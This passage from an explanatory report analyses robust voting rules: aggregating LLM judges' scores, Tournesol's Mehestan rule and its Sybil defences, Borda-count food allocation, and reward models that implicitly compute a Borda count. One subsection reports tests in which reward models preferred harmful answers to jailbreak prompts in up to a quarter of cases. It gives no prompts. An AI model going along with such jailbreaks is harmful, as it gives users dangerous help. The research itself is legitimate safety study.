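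They never tested the rules at these rates. In the runs without added corruption they left out the unreadable reports, and the next rate they tried was 10 percent. A rough calculation can assume an answer with a true score of 3, a panel whose ordinary error is about 1 point, and judges who each independently record a zero at the natural rate. At 0.59 percent, the zeros raise the mean's error by about 0.9 percent, which is no more than switching to the geometric median typically adds. At 3.38 percent, they raise the mean's error by about 5 percent and the geometric median's by about 1.5 percent, so switching helps modestly.

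Unreadable outputs, however, have a simpler remedy than either rule. The parser detects the failure, so a developer can discard that report and average the rest, as the researchers did in their uncorrupted runs. A robust rule is more useful against readable scores that are badly wrong, but nobody has measured how often those occur or whether they are scattered or agree with one another. Acharya and colleagues call a large test on naturally occurring failures the most important next step. They have released about 28,000 of their judges' reports, which others could use to start such a test.

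## Rating online videos with missing votes and hostile accounts

Tournesol is a public website where volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos and report which one they would recommend more widely. The site calculates a score for each video from these comparisons and recommends the videos with high scores. The 2024 revision of *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons. That is about 19 comparisons per user, so the average user has judged at most 38 of the 35,000 videos.

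The rules in the earlier sections generally assume that every voter reports on every option. The geometric median uses the distance from a point to each voter's vector, which is undefined if the vector has gaps, and the Borda count needs full rankings. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) presents a rule called Mehestan, designed for voters who each score only a few options.

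Mehestan also handles voters who use different scales. For example, some peer reviewers seldom go beyond a weak accept or a weak reject, and others are harsh with every paper. Each voter in effect has their own units, and earlier in this report the units of a single objective were enough to change the winner. Allouah and colleagues therefore treat two voters as agreeing if multiplying one voter's scores by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other's.

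### A good video with harsh raters

Suppose five voters agree that video A is the worst of four, and that B, C and D are each better than the one before by the same amount. Three of them are generous raters who score only B and C. The other two are harsh and score all four.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 3 generous voters | – | 7 | 9 | – |
| Each of 2 harsh voters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
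| Median of the raw scores | 1 | 7 | 9 | 4 |

D comes third even though all five voters consider it the best, because only the harsh raters scored it. Nobody lied or made a mistake, so protection against corrupted reports would not help.

Rescaling each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1 isn't enough either. The generous voters then score B at 0 and C at 1, and the harsh voters score the four videos at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The medians are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so A ties with B and C ties with D.

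Allouah and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every rule that rescales each voter's scores separately and then combines them option by option can fail to recover an opinion that all the voters share. In their counterexample, the options have true scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each voter scores the first two options and one other. After rescaling, that other option always gets a 1, whether its true score is 10 or 1,000. To recover the shared opinion, a rule has to compare the voters' scales.

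### A cap on each voter's influence

With so many videos, an attacker can pick one that nobody else has scored. The median is then whatever the attacker reports. The median's breakdown point of one half gives no protection, because the attacker has cast all the votes on that video.

Allouah and colleagues instead put a cap on influence. They call a rule L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter changes the score of each option by at most L:

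|score with voter n − score without voter n| ≤ L.

F attackers can therefore move a score by at most FL. A voter who replaces an honest ballot with a false one can move it by up to 2L, since this is equivalent to removing one ballot and adding another.

The ordinary median fails this test even with many voters. If 500 voters score a video at 0 and 500 score it at 10, one more voter can decide between the two. The quadratically regularized median passes. It is the number z that minimizes

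z²/(2L) + |z − θ₁| + … + |z − θₖ|,

where θ₁, …, θₖ are the scores that the option received. Each voter pulls z toward their own score with a force of 1, as under the geometric median. The first term acts like a spring that pulls z back toward zero with a force of z/L.

Removing a voter changes the total pull by at most 1. Moving z by L changes the spring's force by 1, and the other voters' pulls can only add to this resistance, so z moves by at most L. With L = 0.1, if the only voter is an attacker who reports a million, the score is 0.1. In the tie between 0 and 10, the score is 0, and an extra voter at 10 raises it to 0.1.

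The spring also limits the influence of honest voters. If three honest voters each score a video at 5, the result is 0.3, and it takes 50 such voters to reach 5. Videos with few raters therefore stay near zero, however good they are.

### A mean with the same cap

Mehestan also needs a capped version of the mean, the Lipschitz-robustified mean. For N scores, it first finds a center c, which is the quadratically regularized median with L/4 in place of L. It then moves every score outside the range

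c − LN/4 to c + LN/4

to the nearer end of that range, and takes the mean. One voter can change the result by at most L/4 through the center, L/4 through the width of the range and L/2 through their own score, which adds up to L.

The range widens as more voters take part. If all scores lie between −Δ and Δ and at least 8Δ/L voters take part, the scores all fall within the range and the result equals the ordinary mean. For scores between −2 and 2 and L = 0.1, 160 voters are enough.

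### Mehestan step by step

The example with five voters shows how the steps work if L is so large that the caps have no effect.

1. **Normalize each voter.** Mehestan rescales each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1. The generous voters now have 0 for B and 1 for C, and the harsh voters have 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
2. **Align the widths.** For voters n and m, Mehestan takes every pair of options that both scored and that each scored differently, and averages the ratio of m's gap to n's gap. The robustified mean of these ratios over all comparable voters m, including n, is voter n's scaling factor. The ratios are 1, 1, 1, 1/3 and 1/3 for a generous voter, with a mean of 0.73, and 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1 for a harsh voter, with a mean of 2.2. After scaling, all five voters have a gap of 0.73 between B and C.
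3. **Align the positions.** Mehestan averages the differences between two voters' scaled scores on the options they share. For voter n, it again takes the robustified mean of these averages over all voters who share an option with n, including n. This adds 0.29 to the generous voters' scores and subtracts 0.44 from the harsh voters'. Now everyone has B at 0.29 and C at 1.03.
4. **Combine the scores.** The quadratically regularized median of each option's scores gives −0.44, 0.29, 1.03 and 1.76. D comes first, and the steps are equal again.

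In step 2, the algorithm subtracts 1 from the ratios before averaging them and adds 1 back afterwards, so a voter who can't be compared with anyone keeps a factor of 1.

Aligning the scales lets attackers distort other voters' scales and so affect videos the attackers never scored. To limit the total effect to L, Mehestan runs both capped tools with a cap of L/7. One voter can then change another's scores by at most L/7 in step 2 and 5L/7 in step 3, and the last step adds up to another L/7.

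### When the rule recovers a shared opinion

The cap would be easy to satisfy by giving every video a score of zero. Allouah and colleagues therefore prove a second property, sparse unanimity. Mehestan recovers the voters' common opinion, up to a change of scale, if three conditions hold:

- all voters agree, apart from their scales and the options they left out;
- every two voters have at least two options in common that each of them scored differently;
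- at least N₀ voters scored each option.

Their formula for the number of voters is

N₀ = (8/L) × (largest gap / smallest gap)²,

where the gaps are between the true scores of options that are not tied. In the example the ratio is 3, so with L = 0.1 each video needs 720 voters. The 8 looks too small to me, because Mehestan runs the robustified mean with L/7, and the proof then seems to require seven times as many voters.

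The two theorems together limit what attackers can do to a unanimous electorate. F attackers can move each score by at most FL. Neighboring videos in the example end up 0.73 apart, so with L = 0.1 it takes at least four attackers to reverse two of them. That is a weak guarantee for videos with 720 honest raters each, and a smaller L raises the number of attackers and the number of honest raters needed in the same proportion. The actual resistance is probably much greater, since hundreds of voters who agree hold the median in place, so the cap on each attacker's influence matters most for videos with few raters.

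Neither theorem establishes which result is right when honest voters disagree. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no capped rule can always recover an opinion that only a majority of active voters share. They also leave open how much a voter can gain by misreporting, which is where the geometric median earlier showed its limits.

### Simulated voters

The experiments used 150 simulated voters and 300 options, with 20 runs per setting. Honest voters all had the same opinion but expressed it on random scales, and each scored between 2.5 and 20 percent of the options open to them. Half of the voters never scored the best 20 percent of options, and the other half never scored the worst 20 percent. The researchers measured the correlation between each rule's scores and the true ones.

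Without attackers, Mehestan recovered the true scores well once voters scored enough options. The median of raw scores and the median of scores rescaled separately for each voter did not. But when voters scored the fewest options, 2.5 percent of the total, Mehestan did worse than the rescaled median. At that level, two voters have fewer than 0.2 options in common on average, so most pairs of voters cannot be compared.

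The researchers then added attackers, up to about 14 percent of voters, who all submitted the same random scores for every option. Each honest voter scored about 8 percent of the options, so attackers outnumbered honest voters on the average option once they made up more than 7.4 percent of all voters. Mehestan with L = 0.1 withstood the attack better than Mehestan without a cap, which did poorly. Without attackers, the cap reduced accuracy only slightly.

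The theorem doesn't apply here, so these results are separate evidence. With 300 different true scores, the largest gap is at least 299 times the smallest, so the formula requires more than seven million voters per option. The attack was also fairly mild, because the attackers submitted random scores. Real attackers would more likely concentrate on a few videos with hardly any honest raters.

### What Tournesol runs

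In 2021 the site calculated scores with a method called Licchavi, which *Tournesol* (2021) describes. Since September 2023 it has used Solidago, a series of algorithms that includes a modified version of Mehestan. Tournesol was still active in May 2026, when it updated its browser extension.

Users compare two videos on a scale from −10 to 10, and a generalized Bradley-Terry model turns each user's comparisons into scores. Most users have compared too few of the same videos for the original Mehestan to work, and it would also be too slow for the site's small server. Solidago therefore picks the 100 most active users with sufficient trust, aligns their scales with each other, then aligns everyone else's with theirs. It also skips step 1 and gives less weight to uncertain scores. The theorems about Mehestan do not automatically apply to this version. Hoang and colleagues prove a cap for the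 final step but acknowledge that they have no security guarantee for the whole system.

The final step uses L = 0.1 and aims for the 20 percent quantile instead of the median, so a video that half the contributors love and half hate gets a low score. Tournesol converts the result y to a displayed score of 100y/√(1 + y²) and recommends only videos that reach 20. Two contributors can raise y to at most 0.2, which gives a displayed score of 19.6, so Hoang and colleagues conclude that a video needs at least three contributors to be recommended.

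That calculation assumes that each supporter pulls upward with a force of 1. For a 20 percent quantile, however, a supporter's upward force must be only a quarter of an opponent's downward force. If the opponent's force is 1, a recommendation requires nine supporters. The published formula swaps the two forces, probably because of a misprint, and would give the 80 percent quantile.

### Fake and hijacked accounts

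A cap per account does little to stop someone who can open a thousand accounts. Tournesol therefore gives full trust to users with an email address from an organization where outsiders cannot easily create many addresses, such as the World Health Organization. Other users gain trust when trusted users vouch for them. Accounts without trust still get some voting power, but on each video the total voting power that users receive beyond their trust is at most 2 plus 10 percent of the raters' combined trust.

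If no trusted user has rated a video, fake accounts therefore have at most 2 votes in total, however many accounts there are. Using those votes fully to raise the video's score brings it to 19.6, just below the level needed for a recommendation.

An attacker who hijacks one fully trusted account can use it to vouch for fake accounts. Hoang and colleagues prove that a user's vouches can add at most four times that user's own trust to the system, so the hijacked and fake accounts could have a combined trust of up to 5, plus 2.5 in extra voting power. With these 7.5 votes, the score could reach 60 at full force, or 18.4 at a quarter of it. Whether one hijacked account can get an obscure video recommended therefore depends on which version of the formula the site runs.

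Hoang and colleagues tested the defenses on 30 simulated users, some of whom wanted the opposite of what the others did. A low cap helped against these users, and a higher one was more accurate when most users were trustworthy. Their evaluation of the live site covers its size, the distribution of scores and favorable comments from several active users. It doesn't measure attacks or count suspicious accounts, so it provides no evidence of how well the defenses work against real attackers. Outsiders can look for suspicious patterns in the public dataset, but it leaves out the comparisons that users keep private. Hoang and colleagues recognize that attackers could exploit this privacy, and the site gives private ratings half the weight of public ones.

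After the scales were aligned, many scores in the live data lay more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. Hostile users or errors in the alignment could have caused these extreme values. Hoang and colleagues suspect that the site's contributors are far from representative of the public. They consider giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but this would reward attackers for claiming to belong to one.

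## Allocating food donations by Borda count

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, moves surplus food from shops and canteens to food pantries, shelters and similar organizations. A donor calls, a dispatcher picks a recipient, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day a dispatcher places more than 100 donations and often picks whichever recipient is convenient. Twenty percent of the recipients were getting 70 percent of the donations. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues let the people involved build an algorithm to rank the recipients for each donation. Each participant trained a model of their own preferences, and the Borda count then combined the models' rankings.

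A dispatcher, unlike a self-driving car, can wait the five seconds the algorithm takes on average. The models can therefore vote separately on every donation, so the choice of voting rule matters here.

### Training a model of each voter

The voters were three employees of the charity, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers (counting a couple who answered together as one) and six people from donor organizations. The people who eat the food had no vote because the charity had no contact details for them, so the researchers relied on staff at the recipient organizations to represent their interests.

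In a one-hour session, each voter answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two randomly generated recipients should get a donation. One might be a pantry ten minutes away that serves 500 people and had a delivery last week, and the other a shelter 40 minutes away that serves 50 people in a poorer area and has gone 12 weeks without one. The descriptions also covered income, access to fresh food and the number of recent donations. The researchers used each voter's answers to fit a vector of weights, with the same kind of model that Noothigattu and colleagues used for Moral Machine.

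Fifteen voters also wrote a scoring rule by hand and later chose between it and their fitted model. For the 14 with complete results, the fitted models predicted an average of 83 percent of the answers to 50 new questions, and the handwritten rules predicted 78 percent. The fitted models' accuracy ranged from 56 to 94 percent.

Ten of the 15 voters chose the fitted model. One kept his own rule, although it predicted 76 percent of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90 percent, because he thought a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case choices. An employee found that the questions made her think about travel time, while writing a rule made her think about poverty and income. The theory behind using the Borda count here assumes that each voter has one true ranking for a model to predict, but these responses make that uncertain.

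### The vote on one donation

Nearly all the voters wanted some groups to count for more than others. Averaging their proposals gave 46 percent of the votes to the employees, 24 to the recipients, 19 to the volunteers and 11 to the donors. The members of each group share its votes equally, so each employee has about 15.3 votes out of 100 and each donor about 1.8.

Suppose four recipients could take a donation, and the models within each group agree:

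| Group | Votes | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 46 | A, B, C, D |
| Recipients | 24 | C, B, D, A |
| Volunteers | 19 | D, B, C, A |
| Donors | 11 | C, B, A, D |

B gets 2 points from each of the 100 votes, or 200 in total. C gets 170, A 149 and D 81. B wins although no group ranks it first. Compromises like this seem to have been common, because the recommendations often included none of the groups' first choices, and seven participants asked to see those first choices as well.

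The dispatcher sees the top 12 recipients, with each one's Borda score and its average rank in each group, and makes the final decision. Almost all the participants wanted a person to keep that role.

### Results on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| | Dispatchers | Borda vote |
|---|---|---|
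| Gini index of donations per recipient | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations to 100 if one recipient gets them all. Choosing recipients at random gave an index of 32, so the vote closed most of the gap between the dispatchers' index and that of random choice. The vote also sent food to poorer areas and over slightly shorter distances.

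However, the comparison is biased in the algorithm's favor. The simulation checked that a recipient was open and accepted the type of food donated, but not whether it had room that day or whether a volunteer would have made the trip. It also included no other voting rule, so it can't show that the improvement came from the Borda count specifically. Every group's average model gave high weight to distance and favored needier recipients, and most sensible ways of combining such models would probably have spread the donations more evenly.

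### What the participants thought

Five participants liked that the Borda count gives every recipient a score, and four found it democratic. Three had trouble thinking of any alternative, and the researchers did not offer one, so these answers show that participants accepted the rule but not that they preferred it to others.

All the participants said that the charity's openness to their views increased their trust in the algorithm and the charity, and eight came to view the charity more favorably. But one volunteer also said she trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. By comparing models, one employee learned that volunteers cared less about driving time than she had assumed. The interviewers belonged to the team that had developed the system with the participants over a year, which may have made their answers more favorable.

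*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that aggregating individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. This criticism applies at least partly here. Earlier interviews with stakeholders shaped the list of features, but a voter choosing between two recipients could not propose splitting the donation or question how the charity operates.

### Rankings with prediction errors

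The researchers chose the Borda count partly for its simplicity and partly because of a theoretical result. The models predict each voter's ranking with some error, so in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) ask which voting rules are likely to give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones.

They describe the errors with the Mallows model. If a voter's true ranking is σ*, the chance of predicting the ranking σ is proportional to

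φ^d(σ, σ*),

where d is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently and φ is between 0 and 1. A φ near 0 means almost no errors, and a φ near 1 means that the predictions are almost random. Two neighbors in the true ranking swap places with probability φ/(1 + φ), which is one third for φ = 0.5, and recipients farther apart swap less often. The Mallows model usually describes voters who all perceive one true ranking imperfectly. Here each voter has their own true ranking, and the errors are independent between voters.

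Under the Borda count, a recipient's score depends only on its average position. One voter's model may rank it a few places too high and another's a few places too low, but these errors largely cancel over many voters. Large errors in a single ranking are also rare, because the chance of a recipient moving s or more places in one direction is at most φˢ/(1 − φ).

The theorem makes this precise. Let β, which must be above one half, be the probability that a model correctly orders a voter's first choice and the recipient in position κ. For any ε > 0, there is a constant T such that, if one recipient's true average Borda score exceeds another's by at least 2s, where s ≥ Tκ log κ, the predicted rankings of n voters put the two in the right order with probability at least

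1 − εⁿ.

The chance of a mistake therefore shrinks exponentially as voters are added, if the gap is large enough. Kahng and colleagues give no value for T, so the charity can't use the theorem to check whether its 23 voters are enough. The voters also have unequal weights, so if their errors are independent and of similar size, the errors cancel only about as well as they would among 12 voters with equal weights.

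Kahng and colleagues put β at about 0.9 for the food charity. That looks slightly high, since the average accuracy in *WeBuildAI* was 86 percent even using the better of each voter's two models. The noise that a given accuracy implies also depends heavily on κ. If the models correctly order a voter's first and second choices 90 percent of the time, φ is only 0.11. If they are that accurate only for the first and thirtieth choices, φ is about 0.9, and in a long list the first choice falls nine places on average.

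Simulations with 100 voters and 40 options support the theorem. When the true rankings came from a single Mallows model and φ was 0.3 or less, the Borda count never reversed a pair. With more noise, it made mistakes, mostly on pairs that were nearly tied, and the error rate fell quickly as the gap in true scores widened.

### Where pairwise majorities fail

The negative result concerns rules that must return the order given by pairwise majorities whenever those majorities form no cycles. They include Copeland's method, which ranks options by their head-to-head wins, and Kemeny's, which picks the ranking that disagrees least with the voters'. Kahng and colleagues prove that, for any φ and any list of three or more options, there are electorates in which prediction errors will almost certainly change the result if there are enough voters, even though every pair is decided by a large majority.

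In an example with ten recipients, A to J, and φ = 0.5, 60 percent of voters rank the recipients in alphabetical order, and the other 40 percent use the same order but with A last. A beats every other recipient by 60 to 40. In the predicted rankings, a third of the first group have B above A, because the two are neighbors. Hardly any of the second group have A above B, because A would have to move from last place to above B, which is first. A is therefore above B in only about 40 percent of the predicted rankings, which reverses the majority. The reversal becomes more certain as the number of voters grows.

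The Borda count puts B above A in both cases, with true averages of 8.4 and 5.4 points. Both results go against the majority, because A is the Condorcet winner. Even with perfect predictions, the Borda count ties A with E for fourth place. Robustness here means only that errors don't change a rule's result, so the Borda count's robustness doesn't help someone who thinks A should win.

Errors can also reverse a narrow Borda result, however many voters there are, because they don't cancel completely. An error can only lower a recipient in first place and raise one in last place. If the first group grows to 60.5 percent, A's true average is 0.05 points above E's. The errors lower A's expected average to 5.24 and E's to 5.27, so with enough voters E will almost certainly score higher than A. The theorem avoids this by requiring a sufficiently large gap.

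Pairwise majorities do much better in less contrived elections. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) compares five rules on simulated elections with ten candidates and 100 voters, whose rankings come from a Mallows model. Copeland's method and the Borda count were the most robust at every noise level, and plurality was the least. The robustness of Copeland's method suggests that the negative result describes a worst case more than a typical weakness. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) also finds differences between rules under Mallows noise, and attributes them to how sensitive each rule is to local swaps. For the food charity, where the models agree on the main factors, noise alone is a fairly weak reason to prefer the Borda count to Copeland's method.

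### Shared errors and deliberate ones

The guarantee requires independent errors, but some of the errors in *WeBuildAI* were probably shared. Several participants favored medium-sized organizations over small and large ones. A linear model can't express this, because its score must rise or fall steadily with size. These participants' models therefore misjudge medium-sized organizations in similar ways, and averaging their rankings doesn't remove the error. The researchers tried adding squared terms, which can express such preferences, but overall accuracy fell slightly because there were too few answers to fit the extra weights.

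The theorem also does not cover voters who mislead the system on purpose. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) points out that nothing prevents one voter or a few colluders from drastically changing the outcome of a voting rule derived from a model of random noise. A colluder's false ranking can differ from the true one on every pair, which is extremely unlikely under the Mallows model, and several colluders can all skew their rankings in the same direction.

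Lee and colleagues consider it "virtually impossible" for individuals to gain by strategic behavior, because each model votes on many decisions that nobody can predict. This seems too confident, because a recipient's own features are mostly stable even though individual donations are unpredictable. A pantry that serves 500 people could answer every question in favor of the larger organization, and its model would then favor large pantries, including that one, in many votes. Eight of the voters came from recipient organizations and so had this interest. Each controls only 3 percent of the votes, which limits the gain, and Lee and colleagues say that the question needs testing in practice.

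### The tool that dispatchers use now

Kahng and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their implemented system used the Borda count, while Lee and colleagues described field deployment as their next step. Procaccia, one of the researchers, still relies on the 2019 results in the 2026 Harvard lecture *Social Choice and AI*.

The charity's dispatchers have since adopted a simpler tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which their software maker, Food Rescue Hero, introduced in 2024. According to the company's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, the tool grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee, the lead author of *WeBuildAI*. It removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, and moves up those that are nearby or have waited a long time. The company's description includes no models of individual stakeholders and no vote. The tool leaves out local food insecurity because the data have geographical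 gaps, although the participants in *WeBuildAI* wanted need to count.

Dispatchers still make the final choice. In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge reports for Food Rescue Hero that the quarter of recipients with the fewest deliveries have doubled their count since the tool launched. Ridge gives no comparison group, and some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because recipients selected for an unusually low count tend to get more later.

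## Reward models trained on human comparisons as a Borda count

Developers who fit a reward model to human comparisons usually end up with the Borda count by accident, whereas the researchers behind the food charity's algorithm chose it deliberately. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled comparisons of many labelers ranks outputs by their Borda count, even when the labelers want different things. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, cite this as an example of a training objective that contains a voting rule even though its designers meant to stay neutral.

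### From win rates to scores

Take a set of possible answers to one prompt, and let p(a, c) be the chance that a randomly chosen labeler prefers a to c. The developer looks for the scores r that make the observed comparisons most probable. Setting the derivative with respect to r(a) to zero gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over every output c other than a, and σ(t) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a score gap of t. The right side is the average number of rivals that a labeler ranks below a, which is a's Borda count divided by the number of labelers. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a. The fit therefore matches each output's total wins.

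Adding ½ to both sides, as if a also had an even contest with itself, turns the left side into G(r(a)), where G(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all outputs c. G is the same increasing function for every output, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score. The published proof also covers the usual penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite when one output wins every comparison. The penalty only adds another increasing term to G.

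The example of Borda's 21 electors from the first section shows what the fit gets right and wrong. The electors preferred C to A, C to B and B to A, each by 13 votes to 8.

| Option | Wins per elector | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1.24 | 0.33 |
| B | 1.00 | 0 |
| A | 0.76 | −0.33 |

With these scores, the model predicts that C beats B 58 percent of the time and A 66 percent of the time. The true figure is 62 percent for both. The two errors cancel when added, and the model only has to match C's total.

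*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces this matching of win totals back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, though he and those who rediscovered it assumed that one set of true scores lies behind all the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues drop that assumption but make three others: the developer has unlimited comparisons, every pair of outputs is equally likely to be compared, and the reward model can give any output any score. No real dataset or model fully meets these conditions. Developers also usually penalize a language model for moving far from its earlier behavior, so training shifts probability toward outputs with high Borda counts rather than making the model produce only the highest-scoring one.

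### Percentiles in place of utilities

Suppose voter i gives each output a utility uᵢ(a) and always picks the output with the higher utility. Let Fᵢ(x) be the share of outputs to which this voter gives a utility below x, with ties counting half. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that

Borda share of a = average over voters of Fᵢ(uᵢ(a)),

where the Borda share is the fraction of outputs that a beats for the average voter. Mean utility would be the average of uᵢ(a) itself. The Borda count first turns each utility into a percentile within that voter's own range.

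Using percentiles damps extreme utilities. If a voter's utilities are normally distributed, an output that improves from average to one standard deviation above average rises from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Improving from three standard deviations above average to four is an equal gain in utility but adds only 0.13 percentile points.

An experiment tested the theory on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 has utility a for everyone. From 0.8 upward, it has utility 2a for half of the voters and 0 for the other half, so its mean utility is still a. The Borda share rises to 0.9 as a approaches 0.8, then drops to 0.45 at a = 0.8. Option 1, which has the highest mean utility, gets the same Borda share as option 0.45. The fitted reward model followed the Borda count closely.

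### A strong need against a mild annoyance

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a chatbot to help high-school students apply to college and asks its users which answers they prefer. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but most of the users come from wealthier families and would rather read about something else. Suppose that this information lowers utility by 1 unit for each of the wealthier 80 percent of users and raises it by 10 for each of the other 20 percent.

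Including the information gives higher mean utility than leaving it out, since 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2. But the response that includes it wins only 20 percent of comparisons, so its fitted score is 1.39 lower, and the chatbot learns to leave the information out. Raising the gain from 10 to 10,000 would not change the comparisons.

The Borda count limits the influence of people who exaggerate, but also of people with a strong need. Averaging stated utilities would include the grant information, but one user could then remove it by claiming a utility loss of a million. Siththaranjan and colleagues recognize this and warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

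Intensity has some influence if labelers are unsure of themselves. In the Bradley-Terry model, someone who loses 1 from the information still picks it 27 percent of the time, while someone who gains 10 picks it nearly always. The information then wins 42 percent of comparisons instead of 20 percent. It still loses overall, because even the strongest preference counts as at most one reliable vote. If each person in the majority loses 1, a minority with very strong preferences wins once it makes up about 32 percent of the labelers.

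*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) derives a similar limit for preference vectors. If the differences between outputs follow a normal distribution, the fitted vector points in the direction of the average of w(β)β, where β is a labeler's vector and the weight w(β) is smaller the more consistently that labeler chooses. The weight shrinks only as fast as the vector grows, so the labelers with the strongest preferences still influence the result, although the paper concludes that they are ignored in the limit. With independent features of variance 1, a vector of length 10 contributes about 1.9 times as much as a vector of length 1, and making it longer adds almost nothing. Fitting a reward model thus caps each labeler's influence, much as the geometric median does.

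### What comparisons cannot reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recover mean utility from the same comparisons in every case. Suppose everyone gives option A a utility of 0. In one population, half of the voters give B a utility of 3 and half give it −1, for a mean of +1. In another, half give B a utility of 1 and half give it −3, for a mean of −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B when asked to compare them. An algorithm given only comparisons must therefore produce the same answer for both populations, so it is wrong about at least one.

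The problem remains even when labelers are hesitant. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that with just two labelers who follow the Bradley-Terry model, any algorithm's estimate of the mean scores can be off by any amount. For example, an output that wins 60 percent of comparisons may have a score advantage of 0.41 with both labelers, or of 10 with one and −1.39 with the other, for a mean of 4.3.

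Asking labelers for more than pairwise comparisons helps only in part. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying the different types of labeler requires rankings of at least three outputs. But a ranking from a labeler who always answers consistently doesn't show how strongly they prefer one output to another, however long the ranking is. Asking for utilities directly would supply this information, and an ordinary least-squares fit to the answers converges to mean utility, but the developer would have to trust the utilities that labelers report.

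Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order of mean utilities if voters' deviations from the mean are independent across outputs and follow the same distribution for each, and a mild further condition holds. The assumption about deviations is plausible for differences in taste that affect all answers about equally, but it fails for the Pell Grant, which divides users far more than most topics do.

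### Helpfulness and harmlessness as two voters

The conflicting voters can also be objectives. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which labelers chose the more helpful answer with others in which they chose the more harmless one. When a model is trained on both, its input doesn't include the objective used for each choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this dataset, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. The jailbreak rate in the table is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

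| Training data and method | Jailbreak rate | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distributional | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distributional and risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness alone is no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The standard combined model judges helpfulness nearly as well as the model trained on helpfulness alone, but it scores the harmful answer higher in a quarter of the pairs. A harmful answer often does what the user asked, and a high score on one objective can offset a low score on the other.

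The proposed remedy, the distributional method, has the model predict a range of possible scores for each output. A wide range indicates that the labels conflict. The risk-averse version scores each output by the first percentile of its range, so an output that does very badly on one objective gets a low score even if its average is high. This cut harmful preferences from 47 of the 187 pairs to 25. The improvement comes from the risk aversion, since the same method without it did worse than the standard model.

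The researchers had to create much of the conflict. In the original data, the prompt usually revealed the objective, because most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke harmful answers. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite objective. The new labels were noisy, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labelers only 63 percent of the time when it used the same objective as they did. The results are from 2023, on a small, old model, and measure what a reward model prefers rather than how often a chatbot gives in. A developer who knows which objective each labeler used can train two models and combine them explicitly. The distributional method is more useful when nobody recorded the objective.

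### When the majority's choice loses

The first section showed that the Borda count can pass over a Condorcet winner, and reward models inherit this. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three outputs. A is worth 10 to 60 percent of voters and nothing to the rest. B is worth 3 to 90 percent and 1 to the others. C is worth 2 to everyone. The rankings are:

| Share of voters | Ranking, best first |
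|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C |
| 30% | B, C, A |
| 10% | C, B, A |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40 and has the highest mean utility, 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C. But the reward model puts B first, because B's Borda count is 1.3 points per voter and A's is 1.2. The fact that nobody ranks B last, while 40 percent of voters rank A last, is a fair argument for B if the developer knows only the rankings. The argument is weak given these utilities, because 60 percent of voters lose 7 units of utility when B replaces A and nobody gains more than 3.

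*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) reports a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF selects a Condorcet winner if only one person labels each pair. This is consistent with ranking outputs by Borda count, because an output that wins every recorded comparison also has the highest possible Borda count. However, that output is the Condorcet winner of the recorded labels and not necessarily of the whole population, since any one label may come from someone in the minority.

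### Which outputs the labelers compare

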